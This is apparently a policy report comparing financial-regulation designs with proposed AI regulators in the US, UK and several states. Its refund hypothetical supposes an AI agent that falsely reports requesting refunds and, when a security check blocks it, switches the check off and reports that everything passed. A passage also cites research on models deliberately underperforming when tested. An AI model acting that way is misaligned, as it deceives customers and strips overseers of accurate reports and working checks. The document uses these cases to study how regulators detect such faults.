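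Kirk, Toms and colleagues (2026) report in *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* that the review also concluded the FCA can't keep supervising the firms it licenses one at a time when many of them depend on the same AI. If ten banks build their chatbots on one model and an update makes it recommend unsuitable loans, the FCA could receive complaints about all ten before anyone suspected the model. The FCA doesn't normally supervise the model's developer, whereas the Bank of England can examine the banks that create a shared lending risk.

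The Treasury could help by using its existing power to designate a supplier as critical to the financial system, which allows the financial regulators to set rules for the services that supplier provides to financial firms. But it can use this power only if the supplier's failure or disruption could threaten financial stability or confidence in the system. A supplier whose outage could stop payments across the country might meet that test, but one whose bad advice could cost several thousand savers a few hundred pounds each probably would not.

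## The United States: a federal body for frontier models, everyday harms left to others

In June 2026 the American government used a power over AI developers that Britain's AI Security Institute lacks. It placed export controls on the developer Anthropic, which led the company to temporarily disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. OpenAI made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it, according to a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal. Both companies called the measures excessive for the safety problems officials had found. No agency had a legal duty to judge frontier models, so officials improvised with powers meant for other purposes.

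The leading proposals to replace this improvised system cover only catastrophic harm. They would leave everyday harms to the states, the courts and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices.

### How FINRA works

Several of the proposals copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private, self-regulatory organisation for American stockbrokers. It writes rules for its members, examines them, and can fine or expel them. The SEC, the federal securities regulator, approves its rules and hears appeals. FINRA oversees more than 3,200 firms, which fund it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026). Most brokers can't do business without membership, so expulsion usually means leaving the industry.

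FINRA checks that brokers hold enough capital, but much of its work is conduct regulation. For example, its examiners check whether a broker sold a risky fund to a retired couple who needed a steady income. People who want to copy FINRA for AI mostly want a body to deal with catastrophic harm, so they are borrowing its structure more than its function.

The SEC's control over self-regulation has grown greatly. Frazier (2026), in *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*, recounts that in 1934 Congress left stock exchanges largely to govern themselves. As SEC chairman, William O. Douglas said the government would keep a loaded shotgun behind the door and hope never to use it. Self-regulation left gaps, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC more power to change the exchanges' rules and enforce the law directly. Congress didn't generally require brokers to join a self-regulatory organisation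 until 1983.

The courts have also limited what FINRA can do alone. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that it probably could not use a fast procedure to expel Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the case. FINRA changed its rules, and in April 2026 a lower court rejected Alpine's broader challenge. An AI body with the power to keep a model off the market would face the same objection, because its decision could lose a developer billions of dollars. Frazier argues that the Constitution requires a federal agency to supervise such a body closely, but that close supervision brings back the approvals, appeals and delays that self-regulation is supposed to avoid.

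### From a proposal to the White House

In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) recalls proposing such a body in April. In June, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a plan for federal regulation, and Google's plan used the FINRA structure. On 14 July, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published an essay calling for a standards body that the industry would fund and the government would supervise. The heads of OpenAI, Microsoft and SpaceX praised it.

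Under Google's version, as Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy describe it in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, and testers would look for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and deception. Taking part would be voluntary at first, then required for selling a model in the United States once the process had been shown to work.

Three days after Hassabis's essay, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan for an independent AI regulator under the SEC. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing it, but President Trump had not yet seen it. The plan was meant to satisfy both banks worried about cyberattacks and developers tired of unpredictable interventions, and both industries would help set the standards. It was unclear what tests the regulator would require, who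 would pay for it, or what the SEC would do.

On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees, the Associated Press reported. These commitments concern how each company runs itself. No law enforces them, and they can't bind a developer that didn't sign. A FINRA-style body therefore remains a proposal, and none of the frontier-model bills that Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes would create one.

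### Thomas's design

Thomas has worked out the details more fully than the companies or the administration. He would require membership for anyone maintaining a model trained with at least 10^26 operations, the same threshold as South Korea's. Only a handful of models now meet it. The supervising agency would update the threshold and eventually replace it with a test of what models can do. He would not let the members make these changes, because the threshold determines who pays and who votes, and established companies could set it to suit themselves.

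FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. The AI board would also have a small independent majority. Developers would jointly elect the industry governors instead of each receiving a seat, and a new independent governor would need majority support from both groups. Governors would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them.

The board's security matters to Thomas's argument because the Supreme Court has let the president dismiss the heads of almost any federal agency, but the president can't dismiss the governors of a private organisation. The courts also require a government supervisor to approve the organisation's rules, however, and the president controls the supervisor. A hostile president could have the supervisor reject the organisation's rules and budget without removing any governors. Thomas would limit this by requiring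 the supervisor to give reasons, stay within defined subjects and answer to the courts. These requirements should help more against a supervisor who writes bad rules than against one who does nothing.

He considers several possible supervisors and sees a drawback in each. The SEC knows how to oversee self-regulatory organisations but can't judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. A new agency could take years to set up. He chooses the Commerce Department because it already contains the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates frontier models. He would separate CAISI's testing staff from the standards institute that houses them and build the supervisor around them.

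Suppose the supervisor learns that models are getting better at designing pathogens. It could ask the organisation to propose a testing rule by a legal deadline. The organisation's technical staff would draft the rule, its board would vote on it, and the supervisor would approve it or send it back. If the organisation's response was inadequate, the supervisor could write its own rule. Thomas added this threat because an industry body might otherwise do only the minimum the law required.

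A different group of staff would examine developers, from how they choose training data to how they monitor models after release. Models would have to pass safety tests even if only the developer's own employees used them. A developer that disputed a finding would enter talks to fix the problem, and formal hearings would be rare. The developer could appeal to the board, then the supervisor, then a federal court. The organisation could order extra testing or closer monitoring, while the supervisor would handle suspensions and large fines.

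That preference for settlement resembles the habit Hayne criticised at ASIC. Thomas expects competition to keep enforcers honest, because a rule burdens some developers more than others and each wants its rivals examined. Among thousands of brokers, someone usually has a reason to complain, but five or six developers could more easily agree on a rule that none of them found inconvenient.

The money would come from a charge on companies that sell computing power, which would pass the cost to their customers. This would make the organisation less dependent on any one developer, but not fully separate from developers, since Google and Microsoft sell computing power and also build models. The budget would have to cover engineers who cost about $1 million a year each. Congress would set a maximum and a minimum charge. The minimum is a useful precaution because the CFPB's funding had only an upper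 limit, so its acting director could ask for nothing.

Frazier would split the job among several smaller private bodies, each under an agency that already knows the subject. One for hacking might answer to the federal cybersecurity agency and one for biology to the health department, with CAISI setting common thresholds and minimum tests. This would bring in more expertise, but it repeats the weakness of the sectoral design in finance, because no existing agency is responsible for loss of control over a model, and two would be responsible for a model that hacks a laboratory to obtain a pathogen.

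### A regulator that ignores the public's worries

Nguyen and colleagues object to the plans from Hassabis and Bessent on different grounds. They argue that the public would not trust a body that measured only what companies and security agencies fear but ignored jobs, privacy and inequality, and that allied governments would be reluctant to accept its findings. They also compare companies that pay for their own evaluation to the banks that paid agencies to rate their bonds before the 2008 crisis.

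Their remedy starts with funding different tasks from different sources. Money from outside the industry would pay for defining what "safe" means, and developers would pay for shared testing equipment. The evaluators might include both a national security institute such as RAND and a civil liberties group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology. Public interest groups and allied governments would have reserved seats, and tests for effects on people's rights would have protected funding.

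The confusion over London Capital and Finance's unregulated bonds somewhat supports their argument, because employers might similarly assume that a model certified as safe wouldn't discriminate. A body that tested only for weapons and loss of control would at least have to say so prominently on its certificates.

Even if the body's remit included everyday harms, they might later be removed, as British ministers soon removed bias from the AI Security Institute's work. Protected funding would help only if outsiders could check how the staff used it. Some of the public's worries are also hard to test for before a model is released. Evaluators can check whether it reveals personal data or gives lower scores to people with foreign surnames, but its effect on employment depends on how thousands of companies later use it.

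The federal body could test for everyday harms without having the power to punish them. It could pass evidence of bias to an agency that enforces discrimination law, which would preserve some of the benefit of examining a model once for both catastrophic and everyday harms. This would work only if such an agency existed and had enough staff to use the evidence.

### The FRONTIER Act

Congress's main bill, the FRONTIER Act, relies on a government official instead of a self-regulatory organisation. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on 4 June. The draft covered subjects from cybersecurity to teacher training, and would have made CAISI a permanent agency with $100 million a year for three years, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new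 federal AI governance framework*. As one bill, it might have needed review by eight House committees. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte and Trahan split it up, and that eleven bills carrying most of the package passed the House Science Committee in July. The safety rules became the separate FRONTIER Act, which the two introduced on 23 July.

The FRONTIER Act would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security to write the detailed rules, receive incident reports and license private assessors. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), a developer's duties would grow with its size.

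| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious safety incidents |
| Large frontier | Also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years | Publish and follow a safety plan; undergo a yearly audit; report catastrophic risks, including from internal use |
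| Very large frontier | Also had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years | Hire a licensed assessor to judge whether its precautions are good enough |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The model must also have helped with a weapon, escaped its developer's or user's control, or carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as theft without meaningful human supervision. A model that unfairly rejected a million job applicants would fall outside the definition, because discrimination isn't on that list. Many small frauds might fall outside it too, unless officials could treat them as one incident.

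Under the Act, precautions are good enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A more useful model could therefore carry more risk, and the assessor who weighs the two would work for the developer. Nguyen and colleagues compare this arrangement to bond ratings. Assessors must still show that they are independent of the AI industry, and one that approved an inadequately protected model would lose its licence unless it had warned of the problem. But the victims of a catastrophe could sue an assessor only for wilful misconduct.

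The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only after making a new finding. Assessors would have to refer an imminent danger within 72 hours. The developer could demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This should prevent a repeat of June's export controls if imminent catastrophe was the reason for them.

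All of this depends on the under secretary. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the only basis for the office is one line in the Act's definitions, which says that the Commerce Secretary appoints its head. The department traditionally promotes American business, so the under secretary could face the same pressure as regulators in South Korea's science ministry. The Act also lets the under secretary raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so Congress would have to change the law if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power.

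### Building a model and using it

The June draft divided power between the federal government and the states according to whether a model was being developed or used. For three years, states would be unable to enforce laws "specifically regulating the development of" any AI model. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that development meant anything a developer did, or directed others to do, before deployment. States could still regulate how people used AI, and their general laws on privacy, consumer protection and civil rights would continue to apply.

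Whether a harm comes from building a model or using one is a poor guide to whether it belongs with experts on catastrophe or with consumer and employment regulators, as four examples show.

| Example | Stage | Harm | Who could make specific AI rules under the June draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer builds a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen | Development | Catastrophic | Federal government |
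| Training data teach a model to mark down foreign surnames | Development | Everyday | Federal government |
| An electricity company lets an AI agent control part of its grid | Use | Catastrophic | States and federal government |
| A supermarket uses a chatbot to rank job applicants | Use | Everyday | States and federal government |

The draft would reduce protection most in the second example. A state could still punish the employer that used the biased model, but it couldn't require the developer to test for bias before release. The federal safety rules wouldn't require such testing either, because they concerned only catastrophic risk. Trahan's office said the draft would override a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, as well as parts of another on labelling AI-generated content. Both laws deal mainly with everyday harms.

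The grid has the opposite problem. A failure there could endanger far more than 50 people, but the cause might be the company's decision to connect the agent to its controls, in which the developer had no part. Stages are also hard to separate in time because developers keep changing models after release, and a court would have to decide whether each update counted as new development.

The FRONTIER Act as introduced divides federal from state authority better, because it does so mainly by type of risk. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reporting. It would preserve states' general laws, rules for companies that use AI, and protections for children. California could probably keep its law on training data.

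Trahan's office describes all three areas as part of catastrophic risk, but a developer facing a state bias-audit requirement might argue that the ban covers all outside audits. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize" the earlier draft's wording in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

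The Act would also send information mostly in one direction. State attorneys general could sign up to receive developers' safety reports and could sue over violations, but Trahan's office doesn't describe any duty for states to tell the under secretary what they hear from the public. If several states received complaints about a chatbot deceiving its users, nobody would have to pass them to the officials looking for more dangerous deception in the same model.

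### Four states

California already divides oversight of frontier models and everyday harms among different agencies. Its frontier law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The heaviest duties fall on developers earning more than $500 million a year. Developers report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A separate privacy agency has written rules for software that largely replaces human judgement in important decisions, such as hiring and lending. From January 2027, businesses must tell people before using such software and usually let them opt out or appeal to a human. The state's Civil Rights Department handles discrimination by automated hiring tools.

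New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It puts an office for frontier developers inside the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers for both their soundness and their treatment of customers. The department has relevant experience, since it examines companies that know more than their regulators and already requires banks to report cyberattacks within 72 hours, the same deadline that RAISE sets for safety incidents. But the new office won't handle everyday AI harms in general.

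New York City's own law on hiring tools requires a yearly bias audit. The city's consumer and worker protection department enforces the law, but apparently not very thoroughly. It checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. A frontier regulator would neither cause nor fix this kind of neglect.

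According to DLA Piper, Illinois's frontier law, SB 315, is the only one of the three states' laws to require outside audits. The Illinois Department of Human Rights enforces a separate law that forbids employers to use AI in ways that discriminate and requires them to tell workers and applicants when they use it.

Colorado has concentrated on everyday harms. Its 2024 AI Act required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and charged the attorney general with enforcing it. Elon Musk's company xAI and the federal Justice Department both sued. Before any court ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement in May 2026 that relies mainly on telling people when AI is involved. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign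 group, believes the new law removed many important safety and testing requirements.

| State | Frontier models | Examples of everyday oversight |
|---|---|---|
| California | Office of Emergency Services receives reports; attorney general sues | Privacy agency; Civil Rights Department |
| New York | Office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general sues | New York City's consumer and worker protection department |
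| Illinois | SB 315, with outside audits | Department of Human Rights |
| Colorado | No frontier law | Attorney general |

California comes closest to separating AI oversight by type of harm, but it has several regulators for everyday harms instead of one. An applicant there could complain to the privacy agency about a lack of notice and to the Civil Rights Department about bias, and it is possible that neither would see the whole problem. In Utah, a 2026 bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, would have covered both types of harm in one law. It would have required large developers to publish a safety plan and, for popular chatbots that children might use, a child protection plan. The bill died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable".

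### The Federal Trade Commission

The FTC is the closest thing the United States has to a national conduct regulator for AI. Its general powers over unfair and deceptive practices apply to a company that exaggerates what its chatbot can do or carelessly uses an AI system on its customers. In December 2023 it barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for security, because the chain's system had wrongly flagged shoppers as likely thieves. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies to explain how they protected children who used their chatbots as companions. But the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first offence, and it has no AI law to enforce that specifies what a developer must test.

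On 1 July 2026 the FTC voted to seek comments on a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's 2024 Act would be "impliedly preempted" wherever it conflicted with federal regulation. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to override state law. The proposal followed a December 2025 executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

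A policy statement doesn't bind the courts, so its direct effect may be small. The reasoning is similar to the OCC's in 2004, when it exempted national banks from state mortgage laws. But the OCC at least supplied a weaker standard of its own, while the FTC would rely on a general ban on deception that was never meant to require bias testing.

States matter more now that the president can dismiss FTC commissioners at will, because federal protection can change with each administration. If a federal law blocked state action on AI, states could not step in the way New York did when it sued Capital One, even when people most needed protection.

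### After the elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, by 259 to 173 or more in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Their first disagreement over AI is about which lawmakers should handle it. Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming House speaker, declined in October to rule out a special AI committee, but Semafor reported that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdictions. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen backed a joint committee with the House but lost the contest for Democratic leader to Chuck Schumer, who hasn't said where he stands.

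These jurisdictions could influence which regulator Congress chooses. A body under the SEC would normally answer to the committees on banking and finance, while an under secretary of commerce would answer largely to other committees. In the House, the FRONTIER Act went to both the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Frank Pallone is in line to chair Energy and Commerce, and Zoe Lofgren is in line to chair Science. Energy and Commerce also writes consumer protection law, so its members could choose to deal with catastrophic and everyday harms together. The eleven bills that the Science Committee has already passed give its members a reason to protect their share of the jurisdiction.

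Trahan is rewriting the Act. On 19 November she published a summary of changes that would turn its limit on state laws into a minimum standard, so states could keep stricter rules, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she would also require audits and disclosure when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

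A minimum standard would protect the state laws, but comparing them with the federal law would be difficult. If the federal law required developers to report more kinds of incident than New York does but gave them more time, it wouldn't be obvious which law was more protective, and whether New York's survived would depend on the answer.

Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports a debate on 1 December in which Fiefia proposed a simpler division. The federal government would handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, and the states would handle child safety, deepfakes and fraud. Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade group, replied that state laws already conflict, and gave the example of laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. That is a fair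 objection to fifty sets of rules on everyday harms, but it could equally support a strong national law on those harms, which the main federal safety bill doesn't attempt.

Several other bills would add to the competition between agencies. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to pause advanced AI development until Congress creates a new federal agency to protect the public. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order the shutdown of systems that cause certain catastrophes. That could clash with the FRONTIER Act, which would give only the Commerce Secretary the power to restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. If both became law as written, a developer that received an emergency order from one department might argue that only the other could issue it.

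Trump can veto any of these bills until January 2029. In September he called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house. If everyone voted, 259 House Democrats would need 31 Republicans to join them, and 56 senators would need 11.

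## Where the comparison between finance and AI holds and where it fails

Nobody seems to have published a proposal to apply twin peaks to AI by name. Twin-peaks regulators already deal with AI in finance. The British regulators examined it together in the Bank of England's *FS2/23* (2023), and Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *AI governance* describes letters that ASIC and APRA sent to Australian financial firms about AI risks. But these agencies regulate the banks that use AI, not the companies that develop it.

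One reason may be that few people have thought about how to organise an AI regulator. According to an article on Lawfare, a website about law and national security, commentators have neglected the question. The closest proposals would create only one of the two regulators. ControlAI, a campaign group, wants to turn national AI safety institutes into independent regulators that license frontier developers. Taylor Owen came closer to a full split, because he wanted emergency AI risks handled separately from consumer ones. According to openparliament.ca, he compared the emergency risks to systemic risks in health care and finance, which already have their own authorities.

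### Borrowing from the safety side

Proposals to adapt financial regulation to AI have mostly drawn on its macroprudential part. In August 2023 Ian Bremmer, who founded the consultancy Eurasia Group, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, called for "technoprudential" governance. Eurasia Group's *Technoprudentialism* (2023) defines this as finding and reducing the risks that new technologies pose to global stability before those risks materialise, without stifling innovation. The approach is modelled on international bodies such as the International Monetary Fund and the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system.

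Eurasia Group's *3 Governance Regimes for AI* (2023) proposes a Geotechnology Stability Board to look for weaknesses, coordinate national authorities and respond to crises. It also proposes a scientific panel to assess AI's risks and an arms-control agreement between the United States and China to limit the spread of dangerous systems. None of the three would help someone cheated by a chatbot. The Financial Stability Board can't give orders to a government or a bank, so an AI board modelled on it would rely on national regulators, and each country would still have to decide how many regulators to have.

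### A capital ratio for AI models

Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, borrows from the international rules on bank capital. His system covers models that developers use internally, which are often more capable than the ones they sell. Riskier models would need larger "buffers", meaning precautions such as cutting a model off from outside networks, testing it more and limiting who can use it.

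Mehta's main measure of risk is Effective Compute-at-Risk:

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the amount of computation used to train the model. A is the model's autonomy on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most autonomous system observed so far. R is the model's reach, also on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most widely deployed model.

Mehta's example is an internal research agent whose training took 3 × 10^26 operations. It has many tools and a lasting memory but can't release software by itself, so A is 0.70. Only about 400 researchers use it, but some of its work feeds into other products, so R is 0.15. ECAR is therefore 3 × 10^26 × 0.70 × 0.15 = 3.15 × 10^25.

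The developer has not fully disclosed which tools the agent can use, so A could be as high as 0.85 and R as high as 0.25. Mehta bases the precautions on these upper estimates, which give an ECAR of about 6.4 × 10^25. That puts the model in his strictest tier, which starts at 5 × 10^25. The first estimate was below that threshold, so a developer that hides information faces stricter rules.

He also discounts testing by people who aren't independent or have limited access to the model. In the example, the developer's own staff did 1,200 of the 1,680 hours of testing, so the total counts as only 588 hours, below the 1,000 that the strictest tier requires.

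A supervisor can learn more from a bank's capital ratio than from ECAR. Suppose a bank has £6 billion of capital and £60 billion of loans after weighting for risk, which gives a ratio of 10 per cent. If it loses £2 billion, the ratio falls to about 7 per cent, and the supervisor knows that the owners must find roughly £2 billion to restore it. ECAR is comparable only to the £60 billion, because it estimates how much damage a model might do, but there is no capital, or anything equivalent, to absorb that damage.

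Mehta acknowledges several other differences. A bank's assets must equal its debts plus its capital, so auditors can check the figures against each other, but nothing in an AI model has to balance in this way. Investors sell shares in a bank they distrust, which warns its supervisor, while no market continuously prices the risk that a developer will lose control of a model. A central bank can lend to a bank that runs out of cash, but nobody could offer an equivalent rescue once a dangerous model had spread.

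Measuring autonomy and reach against the current leaders creates another problem. If a company built an agent twice as autonomous as the current leader, the autonomy score (A) of Mehta's research agent would fall from 0.70 to 0.35 and its ECAR would halve, although the agent would be as dangerous as before. Mehta considers the moving scale appropriate for monitoring the whole industry, but it seems a poor basis for relaxing precautions on any one model.

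ECAR would also miss most everyday harm. A small model that ranks job applicants for thousands of employers would score low, however biased it was, because its training took little computation.

The more useful part of Mehta's proposal may be his plan for acting on warnings, which he points out is different from finding a risk. A government coordinator would send each report to a group of specialists with a prepared response. The coordinator would also look for patterns across companies, such as one trick defeating the safeguards of two developers' models. Supervisors missed this kind of pattern before 2008 when they examined one bank at a time.

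### Evidence, secrecy and expertise

Prudential supervisors can learn from many past failures. About 500 American banks failed between 2008 and 2014, and a supervisor can compare their accounts with those of banks that survived. Everyday AI harm also leaves a lot of evidence. If a company uses AI to screen a million job applicants, a statistician can check whether surnames affected the decisions. For catastrophic AI harm, regulators have little evidence beyond laboratory tests and near misses, which can show that a disaster is possible but give little idea of how likely it is.

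Mehta cites research showing that frontier models can recognise when they are being tested and deliberately do badly. Banks also try to look better when supervisors are watching, for example by moving debts off their books at the end of a quarter, but an auditor can trace the money afterwards. Nobody yet has a reliable way to measure whether a developer is close to losing control of a model. An AI safety regulator would therefore have to rely on judgement far more than a bank supervisor does, and would have less evidence to defend its decisions in court.

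*New rules?* (Davies and Smakman, 2024), a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute, looks for lessons in how Britain regulates finance, medicines and carbon emissions. One of its suggestions, stress testing, avoids part of the measurement problem. Each year the Bank of England imagines several serious but plausible shocks happening at once and checks whether the largest banks would survive them. An AI regulator could ask hospitals and banks what they would do if they had to stop using the most popular model for a week. It could learn a lot from the answers without knowing how likely such an interruption was.

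Finance and AI also differ in how long information must stay secret. A bank supervisor may keep a bank's trouble quiet for a few weeks to prevent a run, but once the bank has failed, an inquiry can usually publish what went wrong. The results of a test that shows how a model could help someone make a pathogen might have to stay secret for decades. The public would then find it much harder to discover that a safety regulator had neglected its work, and the regulator could share much less with other agencies than they could share with it.

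In both finance and AI, companies know more than their regulators. Paech, in *Governing the Digital Economy Demands a Post-Financial-Crisis Scale of Commitment*, traces much of the trouble before 2008 to this gap and wants governments to close it in advance by requiring companies to report. The gap is probably wider in AI, where a few companies employ most of the people who can build or examine a frontier model. Davies and Smakman mention a £10 million fund to help British regulators deal with AI. If a suitable engineer costs about $1 million a year, as Thomas estimated, the fund would pay for about a dozen for one year.

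Paech also argues that financial supervisors could at least agree on stability as a goal after 2008, while digital regulators must choose between privacy, competition, free expression and innovation. That argument applies more to everyday harms than to catastrophic ones. Almost everyone wants to avoid a pandemic or a model beyond human control, although people disagree about how likely these are and how much to spend on preventing them. A regulator for catastrophic harm could therefore have a goal about as clear as APRA's, which a regulator for all everyday harms could not.

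Finally, a government that wanted twin peaks for AI would already have privacy, equality, medical and consumer regulators handling many everyday AI harms. Moving that work to a new agency would split similar complaints between regulators. A rejected job applicant, for example, would need to find out whether a person or a program had turned her down before she knew where to complain.

### A complaint about a refund

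In finance, mistreating customers can cause a bank to fail, as it did at DSB, but compensation claims usually take time to use up the bank's capital. In AI, a single flaw could directly cause both everyday and catastrophic harm.

Suppose a company sells an AI agent that books travel and arranges refunds. Customers complain that the agent told them it had requested a refund when it hadn't. During training, the model earned rewards whenever it persuaded people it had done a task, so it learned to report success whether or not it had done the task. The developer also uses the model internally to write software. When a security check blocks its work, the model switches off the check and reports that everything passed.

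With one regulator, a complaints officer can pass the refund cases to a consumer investigator, who can ask colleagues to test the model. No law prevents this, and the testers already have access to the model. But the officer could also close each case as a separate £40 dispute. The Financial Services Authority overlooked calls from Barclays about Libor in much the same way.

If the testers find the hidden behaviour, the consumer staff want the developer to retrain the model at once so that it stops lying to customers. The testers want the model left unchanged for two weeks, because hasty retraining might remove the visible lies but leave the hidden behaviour in place and harder to find. The head of the agency decides, probably in private.

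If the two regulators had no duty to share information, the consumer regulator could order refunds and make the developer retrain the model without the safety regulator ever hearing about the problem. The complaints would stop, and the consumer regulator would record a success, but the retraining would have removed the clearest outward sign of the danger.

Under a two-regulator system with a duty to share information and a tie-break rule, the consumer regulator must tell the safety regulator about anything that might concern it. An investigator may not realise that this includes a false refund report, so the rule should explicitly cover any complaint about an agent misreporting its own actions. The safety regulator tests the model and uses the tie-break rule to delay the retraining for two weeks. Meanwhile, the consumer regulator can still order refunds and make the developer warn customers.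 The delay needs a strict time limit because the consumer regulator may have to accept it without learning the full reason.

When sector regulators share a forum, customers still complain to whichever regulator covers the business that sold them the agent. If 240 complaints are split evenly among six regulators, each gets 40, and none investigates if the threshold is 100. A forum with a shared database could add up the complaints, but someone would still have to report the pattern to people who can test the model. Britain's forum doesn't include the AI Security Institute, which tests models.

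Some of the steps the warning must go through are the same under every arrangement. Suppose a complaints officer must pass it to an investigator, the investigator to the safety regulator, and the regulator's front desk to its testers. If each hand-off works 80 per cent of the time, the warning reaches the testers about 51 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512).

A legal duty to share improves only the middle step. If it raises that step to 95 per cent, the warning arrives only 61 per cent of the time. Letting investigators contact the testers directly would remove a step, and the warning would arrive slightly more often, 64 per cent of the time.

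More complaints often do little to help, because the same bad procedure tends to lose all of them, as callers who warned the FCA about London Capital and Finance discovered. If each had an independent 50 per cent chance of getting through, at least one of ten complaints would arrive 99.9 per cent of the time. Many people also never complain. Davies and Smakman report an estimate that about 90 per cent of harmful reactions to medicines in Britain go unreported.

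The 80 per cent figure is invented, but regulators could measure the real one by planting test complaints and counting how many reach the right person.

### The cases against the five tests

| Case | Neglect of one goal | Conflict between goals | Information lost | Capture by industry | Hostile government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, two regulators | ASIC enforced the law too gently | Little evidence | APRA told ASIC too little about HIH | ASIC preferred to negotiate | Not tested |
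| Netherlands, two regulators | AFM at first lacked powers | Public disagreement over Zalm; DNB prevailed | Neither checked DSB's wording on risky deposits in time | Little evidence | Not tested |
| Britain, FSA | Bank soundness before the crisis, Libor misconduct during it | Settled internally | FSA missed Libor warnings in its own records | Light touch, with politicians' support | New government split it but kept both functions |
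| Britain, PRA and FCA | FCA failed LCF's savers | PRA can block the FCA; no public record of use | FCA lost warnings about LCF | Little evidence | Not tested |
| United States, CFPB and bank regulators | Fed barely used its mortgage powers before 2008 | Council can veto CFPB rules but never has | OCC failed to follow up Wells Fargo complaints | OCC depends on banks' fees | CFPB survived but lost much of its work |
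| EU, AI Act | High-risk rules delayed | No general tie-break rule | High threshold for some requests to the AI Office | Developers help decide which risks count | Not tested |
| South Korea, one ministry | Promoting AI came before regulating it | Settled internally | Too early to tell | Ministry also promotes the industry | Not tested |
| Britain, AI institute and sector regulators | Institute dropped bias | No general tie-break rule | Institute is outside the regulators' forum | Institute needs developers' consent | Ministers changed its remit without a vote |
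| United States, FRONTIER Act as introduced | Covers only catastrophic harm | Little overlap between goals | No stated duty for states to pass on complaints | Developers hire their assessors | President controls the department |

The finance rows are based on long public inquiries, while the AI rows mostly describe laws that officials have barely begun to enforce or that Congress hasn't passed. Governments tend to hold inquiries after failures, and a regulator that keeps customers safe and banks solvent leaves much less of a record. The finance rows therefore probably make every design look worse than it was.

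### The case for one regulator

A single regulator could examine each frontier model once for both kinds of harm. In the refund example, officials looking only for consumer fraud or only for loss of control could each miss half of the evidence. A single regulator would also make the best use of scarce experts. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, the blogger oliritchie adds that governments could give the few frontier companies one set of requirements instead of having several regulators solve the same problem in different ways.

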